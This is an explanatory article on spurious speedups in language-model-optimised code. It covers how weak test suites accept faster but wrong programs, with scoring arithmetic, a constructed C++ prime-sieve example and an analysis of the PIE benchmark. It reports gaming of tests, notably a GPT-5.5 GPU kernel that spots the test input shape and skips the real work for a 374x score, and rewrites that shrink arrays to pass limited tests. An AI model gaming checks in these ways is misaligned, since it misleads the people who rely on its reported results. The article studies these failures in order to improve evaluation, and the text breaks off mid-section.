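# Spurious speedups in code optimised by language models: when weak tests accept a faster but wrong program

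## How optimised code is scored and what counts as a spurious speedup

Program optimisation means rewriting working software so that it does the same job in less time. Compilers have long automated part of this, and large language models now attempt the parts that used to need a programmer, such as replacing an algorithm or choosing a different data structure. A spurious speedup is a measured gain in speed that exists only because the new program skips required work and the tests do not detect the omission. The edit that causes it is a test-invisible shortcut, which omits or narrows work that no test in the suite exercises. A typical shortcut lowers an allocation constant, a number fixed in the source code that sets the size of an array and often the length of the loops that fill it. A smaller array takes less time to fill, and the program fails only when an input is too large for it.

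Researchers use measured speedups to rank models, and increasingly to train them. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) include running time in the training reward, and they warn that weak tests can corrupt this reward.

### The task and its tests

The model starts from a reference program, the slower original whose behaviour the rewrite must preserve. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Shypula, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the PIE dataset, whose test set has 978 reference programs, all C++ solutions to programming-contest problems. Each contest problem has an input contract, the stated set of inputs a program must handle, such as "n is at most 1,000,000". The model reads the slow program and an instruction to improve its performance, then returns a complete new program, which is tested for correctness and timed to determine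 its score.

Each test pairs an input with the output that a correct program should print. PIE rejected any rewrite that failed even one test. The median problem in its test set had 104 tests, whereas a contract that allows a million values of n allows a million different runs. The runs most likely to go wrong are often edge cases, which are permitted inputs that have an unusual form or are at or near a limit of the contract. *An Experimental Study of Real-Life LLM-Proposed Performance Improvements* (Yi, Gay and Leitner, 2025) uses the term "plausible", from research on automatic program repair, for a patch that compiles and passes its unit tests. It does not call such a patch correct, because the unit tests may miss edge cases.

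Optimised code is easier to check than code written from scratch in one respect: the reference program already exists, so an evaluator can get the right answer for a new input by running it. Running two programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs is called differential testing. How many errors it catches depends on which inputs the evaluator chooses.

Newer benchmarks set larger tasks and hold some tests back. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent (a model with tools for editing, building and running software) eight hours to speed up a complete scientific application. While it works, the agent can run a public test, which typically covers two inputs. Afterwards, a private verifier rebuilds the program and runs hidden tests, which the model does not see when it writes the program. These typically cover four inputs, many of them larger than the public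 ones or freshly randomised. Sixteen agents each attempted 32 tasks. Of the 512 outcomes, 472 passed the correctness checks, and 346 of those programs ran at least 1.25 times as fast as the original.

### From running times to a score

Speedup is the running time of the reference program divided by the running time of the rewrite. If the reference program takes 12 seconds and the rewrite takes 2, the speedup is 6, usually written 6×.

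Shypula and colleagues report three figures for each model: the share of rewrites that pass every test, the share that pass and are at least 10% faster, and the mean speedup. The 10% threshold prevents trivial differences from counting as improvements, and later papers such as *FasterPy* (2025) and *Multi-level Code Optimization via Mixture of Prompts* (2026) also use it. A rewrite that fails a test or runs slower than the original counts as a speedup of 1.0 in the mean, because a user could keep running the original.

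Suppose a model rewrites three programs. Program A's running time drops from 12 seconds to 2 and it passes its tests, for a speedup of 6. Program B's drops from 10 seconds to 1, but the rewrite is wrong and a test catches it, so its speedup is scored as 1.0. Program C is correct but slows from 4 seconds to 5, so it also scores 1.0. The mean speedup is (6 + 1 + 1) / 3, or 2.67, and one program in three has improved by at least 10%.

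Without the one test that caught B, B counts as 10 in the mean and the model's score rises to 5.67, even though the three programs are unchanged.

Other scoring rules weaken or strengthen this effect. *HPC-Bench* (2026) gives a failed candidate a speedup of zero. Liu and colleagues' main score is the average share of running time saved, with zero for a failure, but they also report a geometric mean, in which failures again count as 1.0. *Multi-level Code Optimization via Mixture of Prompts* adds an overall speedup, which is the total of the old running times divided by the total of the new ones. The table below applies these rules to programs A, B and C. In the row for total times, the old program stays in place if the rewrite fails or is slower.

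| Scoring rule | A test catches B | No test catches B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean speedup, failures count as 1.0 | 2.67 | 5.67 |
| Mean speedup, failures count as 0 | 2.27 | 5.60 |
| Geometric mean, failures count as 1.0 | 1.82 | 3.91 |
| Total old time / total new time | 1.63 | 3.71 |
| Average share of time saved | 28% | 58% |

Every scoring rule roughly doubles the score for one wrong program. The choice of rule also affects how the same programs rank. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares eight submissions that appear on two public leaderboards, GSO and SWE-fficiency, and finds that the two rank 9 of the 28 possible pairs differently. SWE-fficiency uses a harmonic mean, which gives very low values heavy weight, so the worst ten of its 498 tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of a submission's score weight.

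Most models also get more than one attempt. Under best-of-k, the evaluator generates k rewrites and keeps the fastest one that passes the tests. This can raise the measured speedup a lot. The strongest model that Shypula and colleagues trained, a version of GPT-3.5, went from a mean speedup of 3.02 with one attempt to 6.86 with eight. But best-of-k can also favour wrong programs. If seven rewrites are real improvements and the eighth is fastest because it takes a shortcut that breaks the program in a way the tests miss, the evaluator keeps the eighth.

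### Four kinds of accepted gain

The clearest gain comes from a better algorithm. One program in PIE adds up the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, and its faster counterpart computes N(N+1)/2. The loop takes longer as N grows and the formula does not, so the speedup increases with N.

A constant-factor gain makes an algorithm's steps faster without changing the algorithm itself. The usual example in C++ is reading input with the older and often faster `scanf` instead of the standard `cin`. This is simple but legitimate, and on a problem with a lot of input it can matter more than any other change.

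Some rewrites have input-dependent gains, meaning that they are correct on every input but much faster only on inputs like those in the tests. Another PIE program computes factorials modulo a large prime. The slow version fills a table of about 100,000 factorials and then prints the one requested, while the rewrite multiplies only as far as the requested n. The rewrite skips nearly all the work when n = 10, but performs about as many multiplications as the slow version when n = 100,000. Measurements on a test suite full of small values would show a big speedup that a user with large values would never see.

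Finally, a speedup is spurious when the tests accept a rewrite that is wrong. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example involving a GPU kernel, a small program that runs one operation in parallel on a graphics processor. The operation was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The standard tests used only inputs between 0 and 1, which ReLU does not change. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checks whether the input has the shape used in the test and, if so, returns it unchanged. The kernel passed with a reported speedup of 374×.

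Only this last kind is a spurious speedup in the strict sense. Shypula and colleagues flagged a milder version in their own results, where 10 of 120 sampled rewrites were faster because they used smaller array constants. Zhang and colleagues describe the ReLU kernel as reward hacking, which means raising a score by exploiting how it is computed instead of doing the intended task. The two terms overlap but are not equivalent, because whether a speedup is spurious depends on what the program does, regardless of whether it came from a careless mistake or a deliberate exploit.

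### Why input-dependent gains are disputed

Liu and colleagues take the permissive view that finding and exploiting structure in the specified workload is part of the skill under test. Some speedups in their benchmark come from such structure, as in one task where the equations have a form that can be solved directly instead of by the usual iterative method. Liu and colleagues add that results at other scales need separate evaluation. Their larger private inputs also limit how much an agent can gain from a change that helps only on small inputs.

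*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) uses a stricter standard. Early runs sometimes reported speedups above 1,000× because the test harness reused its inputs, and a kernel could run faster on inputs it had already processed. The project's rules now forbid caching by input identity and other shortcuts specific to the test samples.

Zhang and colleagues try to distinguish cheating, where a kernel exploits the particular values in the test data, from writing a kernel for one array size. They argue that the latter is ordinary engineering in this field, because fixed loop lengths let the compiler produce faster code. The distinction is sensible, but it gives odd results in borderline cases. Two language models acting as judges flagged a GPT-5.5 kernel whose inner loop always stops at 128 terms. The test used 128, but the reference program's default was 512, and at that size the kernel would silently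 drop three quarters of the terms. The human reviewers reclassified it as legitimate because it was correct for the stated configuration.

They rejected a kernel that computes running products along a row of 32,768 numbers, although they had accepted the one that breaks at other sizes. The rejected kernel fills the output row with zeros in advance and stops as soon as the product reaches exactly zero. With test values between 0 and 1, the product within about 150 steps becomes too small for the machine to represent, so the kernel skips almost the whole row and runs 4.3 times as fast. Its output is still correct for all ordinary numbers, because zero times any finite number is zero. It is wrong only if an infinity or an invalid number turns up later in the row.

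Much of this disagreement is about the input contract. The first kernel is a constant-factor gain if the contract covers only arrays of size 128, but the code is wrong and its speedup spurious if the contract also covers the default size of 512. For the running product, the contract must specify whether infinities are allowed. Once the contract is settled, the remaining question is how to report the speedup. A correct rewrite that is faster only on some inputs deserves credit for those inputs, but a single number hides which ones they are. Yi and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in their study, which scores each task on one benchmark and so could miss a slowdown elsewhere.

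### Timing noise

All four kinds of gain involve a real difference between two programs. Timing noise can also look like a gain. Two runs of the same program rarely take the same time, because the operating system schedules other work alongside them and the contents of the processor's caches differ.

Shypula and colleagues measured timing noise by running 500 pairs of identical programs through Hyperfine, a standard benchmarking tool. Every speedup should have been 1, but the mean was 1.12, with a standard deviation of 0.36, and the top 5% of pairs showed a speedup of 1.91. The mean alone would clear the 10% threshold for an improved program. The times recorded in the public archive that supplied their contest programs were also unreliable, with one submission listed as 2.44 times as fast as another with the same code. They therefore moved all their measurements to gem5, a simulator that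 models a processor in detail and gives a deterministic program the same running time on every run.

Simulating whole applications this way was impractical for most later benchmarks, and noise is still a problem on real machines. When Chambon and colleagues re-ran unchanged code on the computers that were also training their model, its percentile rank against a fixed set of human solutions moved by 41.2 points on average. They switched to a separate cluster that isolates each run. Careful measurement of longer workloads is much less noisy. When Liu and colleagues submitted the unmodified program for each of their 32 tasks, the measured speedups were between 0.923 and 1.017.

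Timing noise matters more when the gain is small. Chen and colleagues re-ran the official human-written improvements from three benchmarks on four types of cloud machine. In SWE-Perf, the median improvement changed the running time by 0.03%, while repeated runs of a task typically varied by 1.41 percentage points. Only 11 of its 140 tasks met the benchmark's own standard for a valid improvement in every re-run. The other two benchmarks, GSO and SWE-fficiency, had somewhat more variation, but their median improvement cut the running time by more than half. In *SWE-Opt* (2026), most model-written patches that passed the correctness checks showed no change in speed beyond noise.

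Repeated runs and statistics can deal with timing noise, but they can't filter out a shortcut that the tests miss, because it saves the same work on every run. The ten shrunken arrays in PIE were in programs that had been timed with gem5, without any noise.

### The two errors of a weak test suite

A weak test suite can accept a wrong program. Testers call such a program a false positive, and if it is also faster than the reference program, its speedup is spurious.

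The same suite can also hide a real speedup. On an input of six numbers, a good algorithm and a bad one both finish almost at once, so the difference is too small to measure. Le, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, found that only 6.11% of 1,538 supposedly faster solutions were measurably faster on the tests supplied with them, though many contained real improvements. Small inputs also lead suites to accept "slow positives", correct programs that are too slow for the stated limits.

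One weak suite can therefore overrate a model on some problems and underrate it on others, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel. Larger inputs help reduce both errors because they make a better algorithm's speedup easier to measure and expose programs whose arrays are too small. They would not have caught the ReLU kernel, because its tests lacked a negative number.

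## How a smaller array makes a program faster, wrong and still accepted

In this constructed example, changing one number makes a program several times as fast but breaks it for most permitted inputs. Suppose a contest problem asks for the largest prime no greater than n, where n can be any integer from 2 to 1,000,000. For n = 5,000, the answer is 4,999. Four programs, A to D, attempt the problem. All their numbers are illustrative. The step counts follow from arithmetic, and the times are based on assumed timings for each program's operations.

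### Four programs for one problem

Program A, the reference program, uses the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds primes by crossing out the multiples of each prime in turn.

```cpp
const int SIZE = 1000005;
bool composite[SIZE];                    // every entry starts as false

int main() {
    for (int i = 2; i * i < SIZE; i++)
        if (!composite[i])               // i is prime
            for (int j = i * i; j < SIZE; j += i)
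                composite[j] = true;     // cross out a multiple of i
    int n;
    scanf("%d", &n);
    while (composite[n]) n--;            // step down to a prime
    printf("%d\n", n);
}
```

A always fills the whole table, even when n is 10. The table has a few more entries than the contract requires, a common precaution against off-by-one mistakes.

Program B is a copy of A with the first line changed to `const int SIZE = 10005;`. The loops also stop at `SIZE`, so B does about a hundredth of the work. It is correct for every n up to 10,004. If the contract limited n to 10,000, B would be correct and its constant-factor speedup legitimate. Under the actual contract, about 99% of the permitted values of n lie beyond the end of B's table.

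Program C keeps A's array but reads n first and fills the table only that far:

```cpp
scanf("%d", &n);
for (int i = 2; i * i <= n; i++)
    if (!composite[i])
        for (int j = i * i; j <= n; j += i)
            composite[j] = true;
```

Program D needs no table. It divides n by 2, 3, 4 and so on up to the square root of n. If every division leaves a remainder, n is prime. Otherwise D moves down to the next number and starts again.

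```cpp
bool isPrime(int m) {
    for (int d = 2; d * d <= m; d++)
        if (m % d == 0) return false;
    return true;
}

int main() {
    int n;
    scanf("%d", &n);
    while (!isPrime(n)) n--;
    printf("%d\n", n);
}
```

The widest gap between neighbouring primes below a million is 114, so D never steps down more than 113 times.

The table below gives the number of crossings-out for A, B and C, and the number of divisions for D. The times assume 1 millisecond for starting the program and handling input and output, 1 nanosecond per crossing-out, and 5 nanoseconds per division, which is slow on most processors. They also use a measured rate of 1.6 GB per second for obtaining new memory, which the next subsection explains.

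| Program | Steps, n = 5,000 | Steps, n = 1,000,000 | Time, n = 5,000 | Time, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full table | 2,120,000 | 2,120,000 | 3.75 ms | 3.75 ms |
| B: shortened table | 17,000 | 17,000, then a read past the array | 1.02 ms | undefined |
| C: table up to n | 8,100 | 2,120,000 | 1.01 ms | 3.75 ms |
| D: trial division | 70 | 1,800 | 1.00 ms | 1.01 ms |

At n = 5,000, B, C and D all print the right answer and run about 3.7 times as fast as A. An evaluator using a test suite whose largest n is 5,000 has no reason to prefer any one of the three. At n = 1,000,000, C is no faster than A, D keeps nearly all of its speedup, and B has no defined result.

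The figure of 3.7 also understates how much work B skips. Without the fixed millisecond, B would be almost 120 times as fast as A, and in a longer-running program the score would be closer to that ratio.

### Where the saved time comes from

Most of B's time saving comes from the filling loops. An optimising compiler can't make the same saving in A, because A fills its table before it reads n, which could be any permitted value. Shypula and colleagues compiled the programs in PIE with `-O3`, a high optimisation setting of the GCC compiler, so the speedups they report are in addition to any the compiler achieved.

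Obtaining memory also takes time. Operating systems hand it out in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. A's table covers about 245 pages and B's covers three. When a program first writes to a page, the operating system finds a free piece of physical memory and erases it, since it might still hold another program's data. Lemire (2020), in *How fast can you allocate a large block of memory in C++?*, timed this on a Linux machine with an Intel Skylake processor. Allocating and initialising 512 MB ran at 1.6 GB per second, while only setting 512 MB to zero ran at 30 GB per second. At the slower rate, A spends 0.6 milliseconds obtaining its table and B spends 0.006 milliseconds.

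That rate varies a good deal with the set-up. Larger pages raised it to 2.4 GB per second in Lemire's test, and a follow-up post, *Allocating large blocks of memory* (2020), reports a still higher rate from touching every page instead of initialising the memory.

A shorter table also uses the processor's caches better. These are small, fast memories that hold recently used data. B's 10 kB table fits in the fastest cache of a Skylake processor, which holds 32 kB, but A's 1 MB table does not. The processor fetches memory in lines of 64 bytes, so once i exceeds 64, every crossing-out in A touches a different line. The processor also stores a limited number of translations from a program's addresses to physical ones. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Concepts overview*, programs that work on a lot of memory slow down when the translation they need is missing. The illustrative times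 assume a nanosecond for every crossing-out and leave out these cache and translation effects, which would make B's advantage somewhat larger.

### Why an untouched array costs almost nothing

Program C declares the same million-entry array as A, but at n = 5,000 it uses physical memory for only two pages of it. On most systems, declaring an array only reserves a range of addresses. The exceptions are mostly simple devices, such as some microcontrollers, whose processors lack the hardware for translating addresses. According to the Linux kernel documentation, when a program reads from an address it has never written to, Linux uses a special page full of zeros, and it allocates a regular physical page only when the program writes something. Lemire notes that requesting a large block in C++ without initialising it takes almost no time per byte.

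Lowering an allocation constant therefore saves time only if the program does something to every element. If someone cut C's array to 10,005 entries without changing its loops, the running time at n = 5,000 would barely change, but the program would break for large n.

B's loops visibly run through the whole array, but some programs do the same thing less obviously. The C++ declaration `std::vector<int> v(1000005)` writes a zero into every element, which can take many seconds for arrays of several gigabytes, according to hackingcpp's *Allocating Uninitialized Numeric Arrays*. An array declared inside a function is left uninitialised unless the programmer supplies at least one starting value, in which case the program sets the remaining elements to zero. The LLVM compiler project's *What Every C Programmer Should Know About Undefined Behavior #1/3* (2011) gives the time needed to clear large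 arrays as a reason why C leaves them uninitialised.

A smaller array saves more time when the program clears it repeatedly. Suppose an input file contains 1,000 separate questions and the program clears its table before each. At 30 GB per second, the clearing takes about 33 milliseconds in total for a table of a million bytes, and about 0.33 milliseconds for one of 10,005 bytes. The same reduction in size can also produce quite different speedups under different compilers, depending on how they translate the clearing. Lemire (2020), in *Filling large arrays with zeroes quickly in C++*, shows that GCC at its `-O2` setting turned the standard library's fill function into a loop that writes one byte at a time, which is much slower than the older C function `memset`.

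The same kind of shortcut is possible without an array. One slow program in PIE prints the 2k − 1 consecutive integers centred on x and finds x by counting upwards from −1,000,000. The published rewrite calculates the first integer directly and is correct. A faulty rewrite could have kept the loop but counted only from −10,000 to 10,000. It would take a hundredth of the steps and pass every test with a small x, but print nothing for a large x.

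### What C++ does when B reads past its array

For n = 1,000,000, B tries to read entry 1,000,000 of an array whose last entry is number 10,004. C++ does not check for this. The LLVM Project explains that checking would require a range test at every array access and pointers that carry information about the array they belong to, which would slow numerical programs severely.

C++ instead classes such a read as undefined behaviour. According to cppreference's *Undefined behavior*, the standard then places no restrictions on what the program does, and the compiler need not warn about it. *Undefined Behavior and IFNDR Annexes* (Berne, Doumler and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the cases for the C++ standards committee. B falls under two of its entries, because it forms a pointer far outside an array and then reads through it.

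In practice, the result depends on what is in memory after the table. On an ordinary Linux system, B would probably behave as follows.

| n | Correct answer | Probable result from B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,004 | 9,973 | 9,973 (correct, within the table) |
| 10,007 | 10,007 | 10,007 (correct by luck) |
| 10,008 | 10,007 | 10,008 (wrong) |
| 1,000,000 | 999,983 | crash |

The array ends partway through a memory page, and the rest of that page is usually zeros. B treats a zero as "not crossed out", so if n falls in that part of the page, B stops at once and prints n, which is correct whenever n is prime. If a tester had added n = 10,007, which is prime and past the end of the array, B would still pass. Entry 1,000,000 would be about 990,000 bytes past the end, where there is usually no page, so the operating system stops the program.

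Only the first row is guaranteed. In the university lecture slides *Undefined Behavior*, Back warns that predictions like "it will crash" do not work for code with undefined behaviour. One reason is that compilers may assume a program never reads out of bounds, and optimise it on that basis. In an example from cppreference, a function searches an array of four elements for a value, but its loop mistakenly checks five. Since a fifth read would be undefined, the compiler may assume the function always finds the value before then, and make it return "true" without searching. A different compiler or optimisation setting could therefore change B's output for large n even if nobody edits B.

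B only reads past its array, but many contest programs store their input in an array, and if that array is too short they write past its end and overwrite whatever comes next in memory. This may not cause a crash either. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes how an overflow can replace a pointer with another valid address, so that the program finishes but gives an invalid result.

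In Java, which checks array accesses, B would always stop with an error when n is above 10,004. A test suite that never uses an n above 5,000 would still miss the failure.

### The factorial program in PIE

Program C is similar to a published example in PIE, where Shypula and colleagues' model replaced a full table of factorials with a running product up to n. The original table, `long long num[100005] = {0,1}`, held factorials up to number 100,004.

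The slow version always performs 100,003 multiplications, while the rewrite performs n. Measured by multiplications, the speedup is about 10,000 at n = 10, 100 at n = 1,000, 2 at n = 50,000 and 1 at n = 100,000. A small gain remains even at the limit because the rewrite never fills an 800 kB table.

The average gain depends on how it is calculated. If every n from 1 to 100,000 is equally likely, the mean of these ratios is about 12, but the rewrite saves only half of the multiplications overall, a ratio of 2. The mean is higher because a few tiny inputs have very large ratios.

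Unlike B, the rewrite is correct for every n from 1 upwards, including values beyond the end of the old table. The two versions differ only at n = 0, where the table holds 0 and the running product is 1. Since 0! is 1, the reference program would be the wrong one if the contract allowed n = 0.

### The chance that a wrong program passes

Let e be the share of the test distribution on which a program gives a wrong answer. The test distribution is the mix of inputs from which the suite's tests come. Suppose the suite has N tests, each an independent draw from that distribution. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − e, so the program passes all of them with probability

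(1 − e)^N.

A program that fails on one input in a thousand has a probability of 0.999^104, or about 0.90, of passing 104 such tests, the median number in PIE's test set. The table gives other cases, including suites of four tests, the average in CodeNet, the public archive that was the source of PIE's programs.

| Share of test inputs that fail (e) | Passes 4 tests | Passes 104 tests | Passes 1,000 tests |
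|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.00002 | practically 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.00004 |
| 0.001 | 0.996 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An evaluator needs roughly 3/e tests to have a 0.95 probability of catching a program that fails on a fraction e of the input distribution, or about 3,000 tests when e is 0.001. With 104 tests, the evaluator has that probability of catching only faults that affect at least 2.8% of the distribution.

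The last row is the relevant one for B because e depends on the values of n that the tests use. If none exceeds 10,004, e is 0 and B is certain to pass, even though it is wrong on about 99% of the values that the contract permits. A million more tests of the same kind would not expose B, and a proof that covered only n up to 10,000 would accept it for the same reason. If the tests drew n evenly from the whole contract, a single test would almost certainly expose B, and one test at n = 1,000,000 would very probably do so too.

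The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, which is rarely true of real suites. Shypula and colleagues added tests that a language model had generated for AlphaCode, an earlier program-writing system. If many of these tests resemble each other, 104 of them may catch no more errors than a handful of independent ones would. The team also removed a small set of tests that took more than two minutes in their simulator. Tests with large inputs are the most likely to take that long, so this step may have removed some that would catch a shortened array.

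Differences between suites weaken the protection further. Suppose one suite in ten reaches the inputs where a shortcut fails, with e = 0.01, and the other nine never do. The average e is still 0.001, but the average probability of passing 104 tests is 0.94, compared with 0.90 if every suite had e = 0.001. With 1,000 tests, it is 0.90 instead of 0.37, because extra tests can expose the shortcut only in the one suite that reaches those inputs.

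PIE's error figures are consistent with this. Shypula and colleagues sorted the cases in which their strongest model failed to improve a program. In 57% of them, the rewrite compiled but failed at least one test. Nearly half of those rewrites failed at least 95% of their tests, and only about one in eight failed a quarter or fewer. So the suite mostly caught programs that failed many of their tests. A program with e close to 0 would usually pass, so it would not appear in these figures.

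### What happens when the evaluator keeps the fastest

A similar calculation gives the risk that best-of-k keeps a shortcut. Suppose each sample has a 5% chance of being an accepted shortcut. With eight independent samples, the chance that at least one is an accepted shortcut is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%. If shortcuts are always faster than correct rewrites, the evaluator ends up with a wrong program about 34% of the time, compared with 5% for a single sample.

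Much of that increase comes from choosing by speed. Suppose half of all samples are correct, 5% are wrong shortcuts that pass the tests, and the rest fail. An evaluator who picked at random from the rewrites that pass would keep a shortcut only about 9% of the time.

But a shortcut isn't always the fastest sample. In the constructed example, D is marginally faster than B even at n = 5,000, so an evaluator who had both would keep D. B is fastest when the correct alternatives still do the work it skips, for example if the other samples only tidy up A or read its input faster. Best-of-k is therefore most likely to pick a shortcut on problems where the model has not found a better algorithm.

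The risk grows with k, and at 40 samples the probability of at least one accepted shortcut is 0.87. Shypula and colleagues drew that many when they compared their model's fastest programs with the fastest human ones. The model's mean speedup was slightly higher, at 9.64 against 9.56. The human programs were the fastest of 118,841 accepted submissions, so the same selection pressure applied to them. The difference is too small to support a firm conclusion, because a single spurious speedup of about 80× adds 0.08 to a mean over 978 programs.

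Samples from one model for one problem are unlikely to be independent either. Several may shorten a conspicuously large table in the reference program, but none will if the program has no table. Suppose each sample has a 0.4 probability of containing an accepted shortcut on one problem in eight and 0 on the others, which still averages 0.05. An accepted shortcut then appears among eight samples on only 12% of problems instead of 34%, but is almost certain to appear on the vulnerable ones.

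## What reading 120 optimised programs by hand showed

Shypula and colleagues also found shortened arrays in real model output. They read 120 of their best model's rewrites and found that 10 were faster because of smaller array constants. They warned that such gains may be spurious. The count dates from 2023 and covers a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which current models far surpass, but researchers still measure new systems on the same programs and tests.

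### The data and the model

PIE draws on CodeNet, a public archive of contest programmers' successive submissions to each problem. Shypula and colleagues paired an accepted solution with a later one by the same person if the later one was more than 10% faster. This gave 77,967 pairs from 1,474 problems for training, 2,544 pairs from 77 problems for validation and 978 pairs from 41 problems for testing. No problem appears in more than one set. Timing the programs took over 42.8 million runs of the gem5 simulator.

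The contest sites had accepted both programs in each pair, so if a programmer shortened an array, the shorter array was probably still long enough. A model trained on such pairs can learn that lowering a constant is a good edit. But it is unlikely to learn when the edit is safe, because its prompt contains the slow program without the problem statement. The array size it is about to change is often its best clue to the largest permitted input.

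The team's best model was GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on 4,085 pairs with especially large speedups and on 1,485 synthetic pairs. For the synthetic pairs, GPT-3.5 wrote new programs, an earlier fine-tuned version optimised them, and the team kept only rewrites that were at least five times as fast. With eight samples per program, the final model reached a mean speedup of 6.86. It improved 87.63% of the test programs by at least 10%, and for 95.09% it produced at least one rewrite that passed every test. Individual programmers' own improvements gave a mean speedup of 3.66.

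### Four categories of edit, and ten short arrays

The team randomly sampled 120 pairs of original and rewritten programs and sorted the edits into four categories to find out where the gains came from.

| Category | Share of edits | Typical edits |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 34.15% | Dynamic programming instead of recursion; a formula instead of a computation |
| Input and output | 26.02% | `scanf` and `printf` instead of `cin` and `cout` |
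| Data structures | 21.14% | Plain arrays instead of vectors |
| Miscellaneous | 18.70% | Removing unnecessary initialisation; using precomputed constants |

These percentages match 42, 32, 26 and 23 edits out of 123. There were only 120 programs, so a few probably received more than one label. The ten shortened arrays were counted separately, across the categories. Shypula and colleagues concluded from these ten speedups that caution is needed and that the tests have gaps, but that the "vast majority" of speedups do not have this problem.

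The call for caution is well founded, but the reassurance is weaker because shortened arrays are the only shortcut the team singled out. They are also among the easiest to spot, since a reader only has to notice that 1,000,005 has become 10,005. Several of the typical edits in the table could hide omissions that are harder to see. Replacing a vector, which grows as needed, with a plain array can introduce a fixed size that the old program didn't have. Removing an initialisation is safe only if the program never relies on the initial value.

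Even a careful reader may not be able to tell from the code alone whether a rewrite is correct. In one of the published examples, the slow program takes three numbers A, B and C and tries every i and j from 0 to 999, looking for A × i − B × j = C. The rewrite tries each i from 0 to B − 1 and checks whether A × i leaves remainder C when divided by B. For A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, the slow program finds i = 3 and j = 0, but the rewrite finds no solution because division by 2 never leaves a remainder of 3. The rewrite is a real improvement if the inputs are guaranteed to keep C below B, and wrong otherwise.

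The same uncertainty applies to the ten shortened arrays. Contest programmers often start from a template with oversized arrays. One such solution, which Shypula and colleagues reproduce from CodeNet, declares two arrays of 1,000,010 entries and uses only the first n. A rewrite that only trims such an array to the contract's limit is still correct. The team does not report running the ten programs on larger inputs. Ten is therefore the number of suspicious edits, and the number of wrong programs among the 120 could be lower, or higher if other shortcuts went unnoticed.

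### How far the rate generalises

Ten out of 120 is 8.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 15% if the cases are independent. Because the team sampled at random, that range is reasonable for the rewrites they drew from. It is too narrow for contest problems in general, because a few problems dominate the test set. *ECO* (Kim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 600 of the 978 pairs come from three problems, and 481 from a single one.

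A random sample of 120 would include about 59 programs for that one problem. If all ten shortened arrays were among them, the rate would be 17% on that problem and zero on the rest, and the average across the 41 problems would be 0.4%. If none were, and the ten were spread evenly over the other problems, the average would be about 16%. The published figures fit either case, since Shypula and colleagues do not say which problems the ten programs came from.

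### What a correction would do to the mean

The speedups of the ten programs are also missing, so any correction to the mean of 6.86 needs an assumption about them. The table below resets a share of the test programs to a speedup of 1.0, the value PIE gives to a failed rewrite. The two columns differ in the assumed speedup of the suspicious programs before the reset, which is about average in one and much higher in the other.

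| Share reset to 1.0 | Mean if their speedups averaged 6.86 | Mean if their speedups averaged 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.57 | 5.91 |
| 8.3% | 6.37 | 5.28 |
| 15% | 5.98 | 4.01 |

In every case the model's corrected mean stays above the individual programmers' 3.66. At a share of 8.3%, the suspicious speedups would have to average about 39 to erase its lead. The table probably overcorrects for shortened arrays, because an evaluator who rejected a shortcut would keep the next-fastest of the eight samples, which might still be a good rewrite. But the corrected means don't account for any other kind of shortcut.

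So the main result looks safe, but smaller differences look unreliable. Adding the synthetic pairs to GPT-3.5's training raised its mean speedup by 0.12, from 6.74 to 6.86. The correction is more than twice that, even under the mildest assumption in the table. A slight difference in how often the two versions shortened arrays could by itself account for the gain.

### Where the large inputs may have gone

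PIE combines about four CodeNet tests per problem with the tests generated for AlphaCode, and leaves out any test that took more than two minutes in gem5. This left a median of 82.5 tests per problem in the training set, 75 in the validation set and 104 in the test set.

Two minutes in gem5 covers very little simulated time. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives PIE's execution limit as 1.4 × 10^10 gem5 ticks, which is 14 milliseconds at the simulator's default of a trillion ticks per second. Contest sites typically allow a program a second or more.

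The claim that this tight limit favoured small inputs is an inference, because Shypula and colleagues do not list the tests they dropped. It may not hold for the programs most at risk. A program that always fills its whole table, like program A in the constructed example, takes almost the same time on every input, so the limit would not single out its large tests. A slower solution to the same problem might still have led the team to remove them.

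An example from Ramasubramanian and colleagues supports the inference for at least one problem. The task is to compute the edit distance between two strings, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one into the other. The slow program reads the strings, clears a table of 1,001 by 1,001 entries, then fills in only the part that the strings' lengths require. One model's best rewrite mainly removed the clearing step and was 5.05 times as fast. A better-trained model also replaced the C++ input and output streams with the older C functions, and its rewrite was 27 times as fast. Both rewrites use the same algorithm as the original.

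If those two changes explain the speedups, clearing the table took about 80% of the original running time and the streams took about 16%. Computing the edit distance and starting the program took the remaining 4%, which is possible only if the strings were short. With two strings of 1,000 characters, the program would have to compute a million entries, which takes longer than setting them to zero, and the speedup would probably fall to about 2. During training, the team timed rewrites on each problem's largest remaining test. If the speedup of 27 was measured on that test, this problem had no test that came close to filling its table.

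Ramasubramanian and colleagues call the faster program a "genuine rewrite", and it does appear to be correct. It stores each string in an array of 1,001 characters, just enough for 1,000 characters and the zero that marks the end. But its speedup depends heavily on the input. The program also shows that avoiding work on a large table can produce very high speedups in PIE, so an average speedup of 20 for the shortened arrays is plausible.

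### What happens when training asks for top speed

Pushing a model to write faster code may make its programs more likely to be wrong. Shypula and colleagues tested a method called performance conditioning, which labels each training program from 1 to 10 according to how close it comes to the fastest known solution. At test time, they prompted the model for a program that scores 10. They compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, using CodeLlama 13B, an open model from Meta.

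| CodeLlama 13B, one sample | Ordinary fine-tuning | Performance conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Passes every test | 55.42% | 38.55% |
| Passes and is at least 10% faster | 12.78% | 32.00% |
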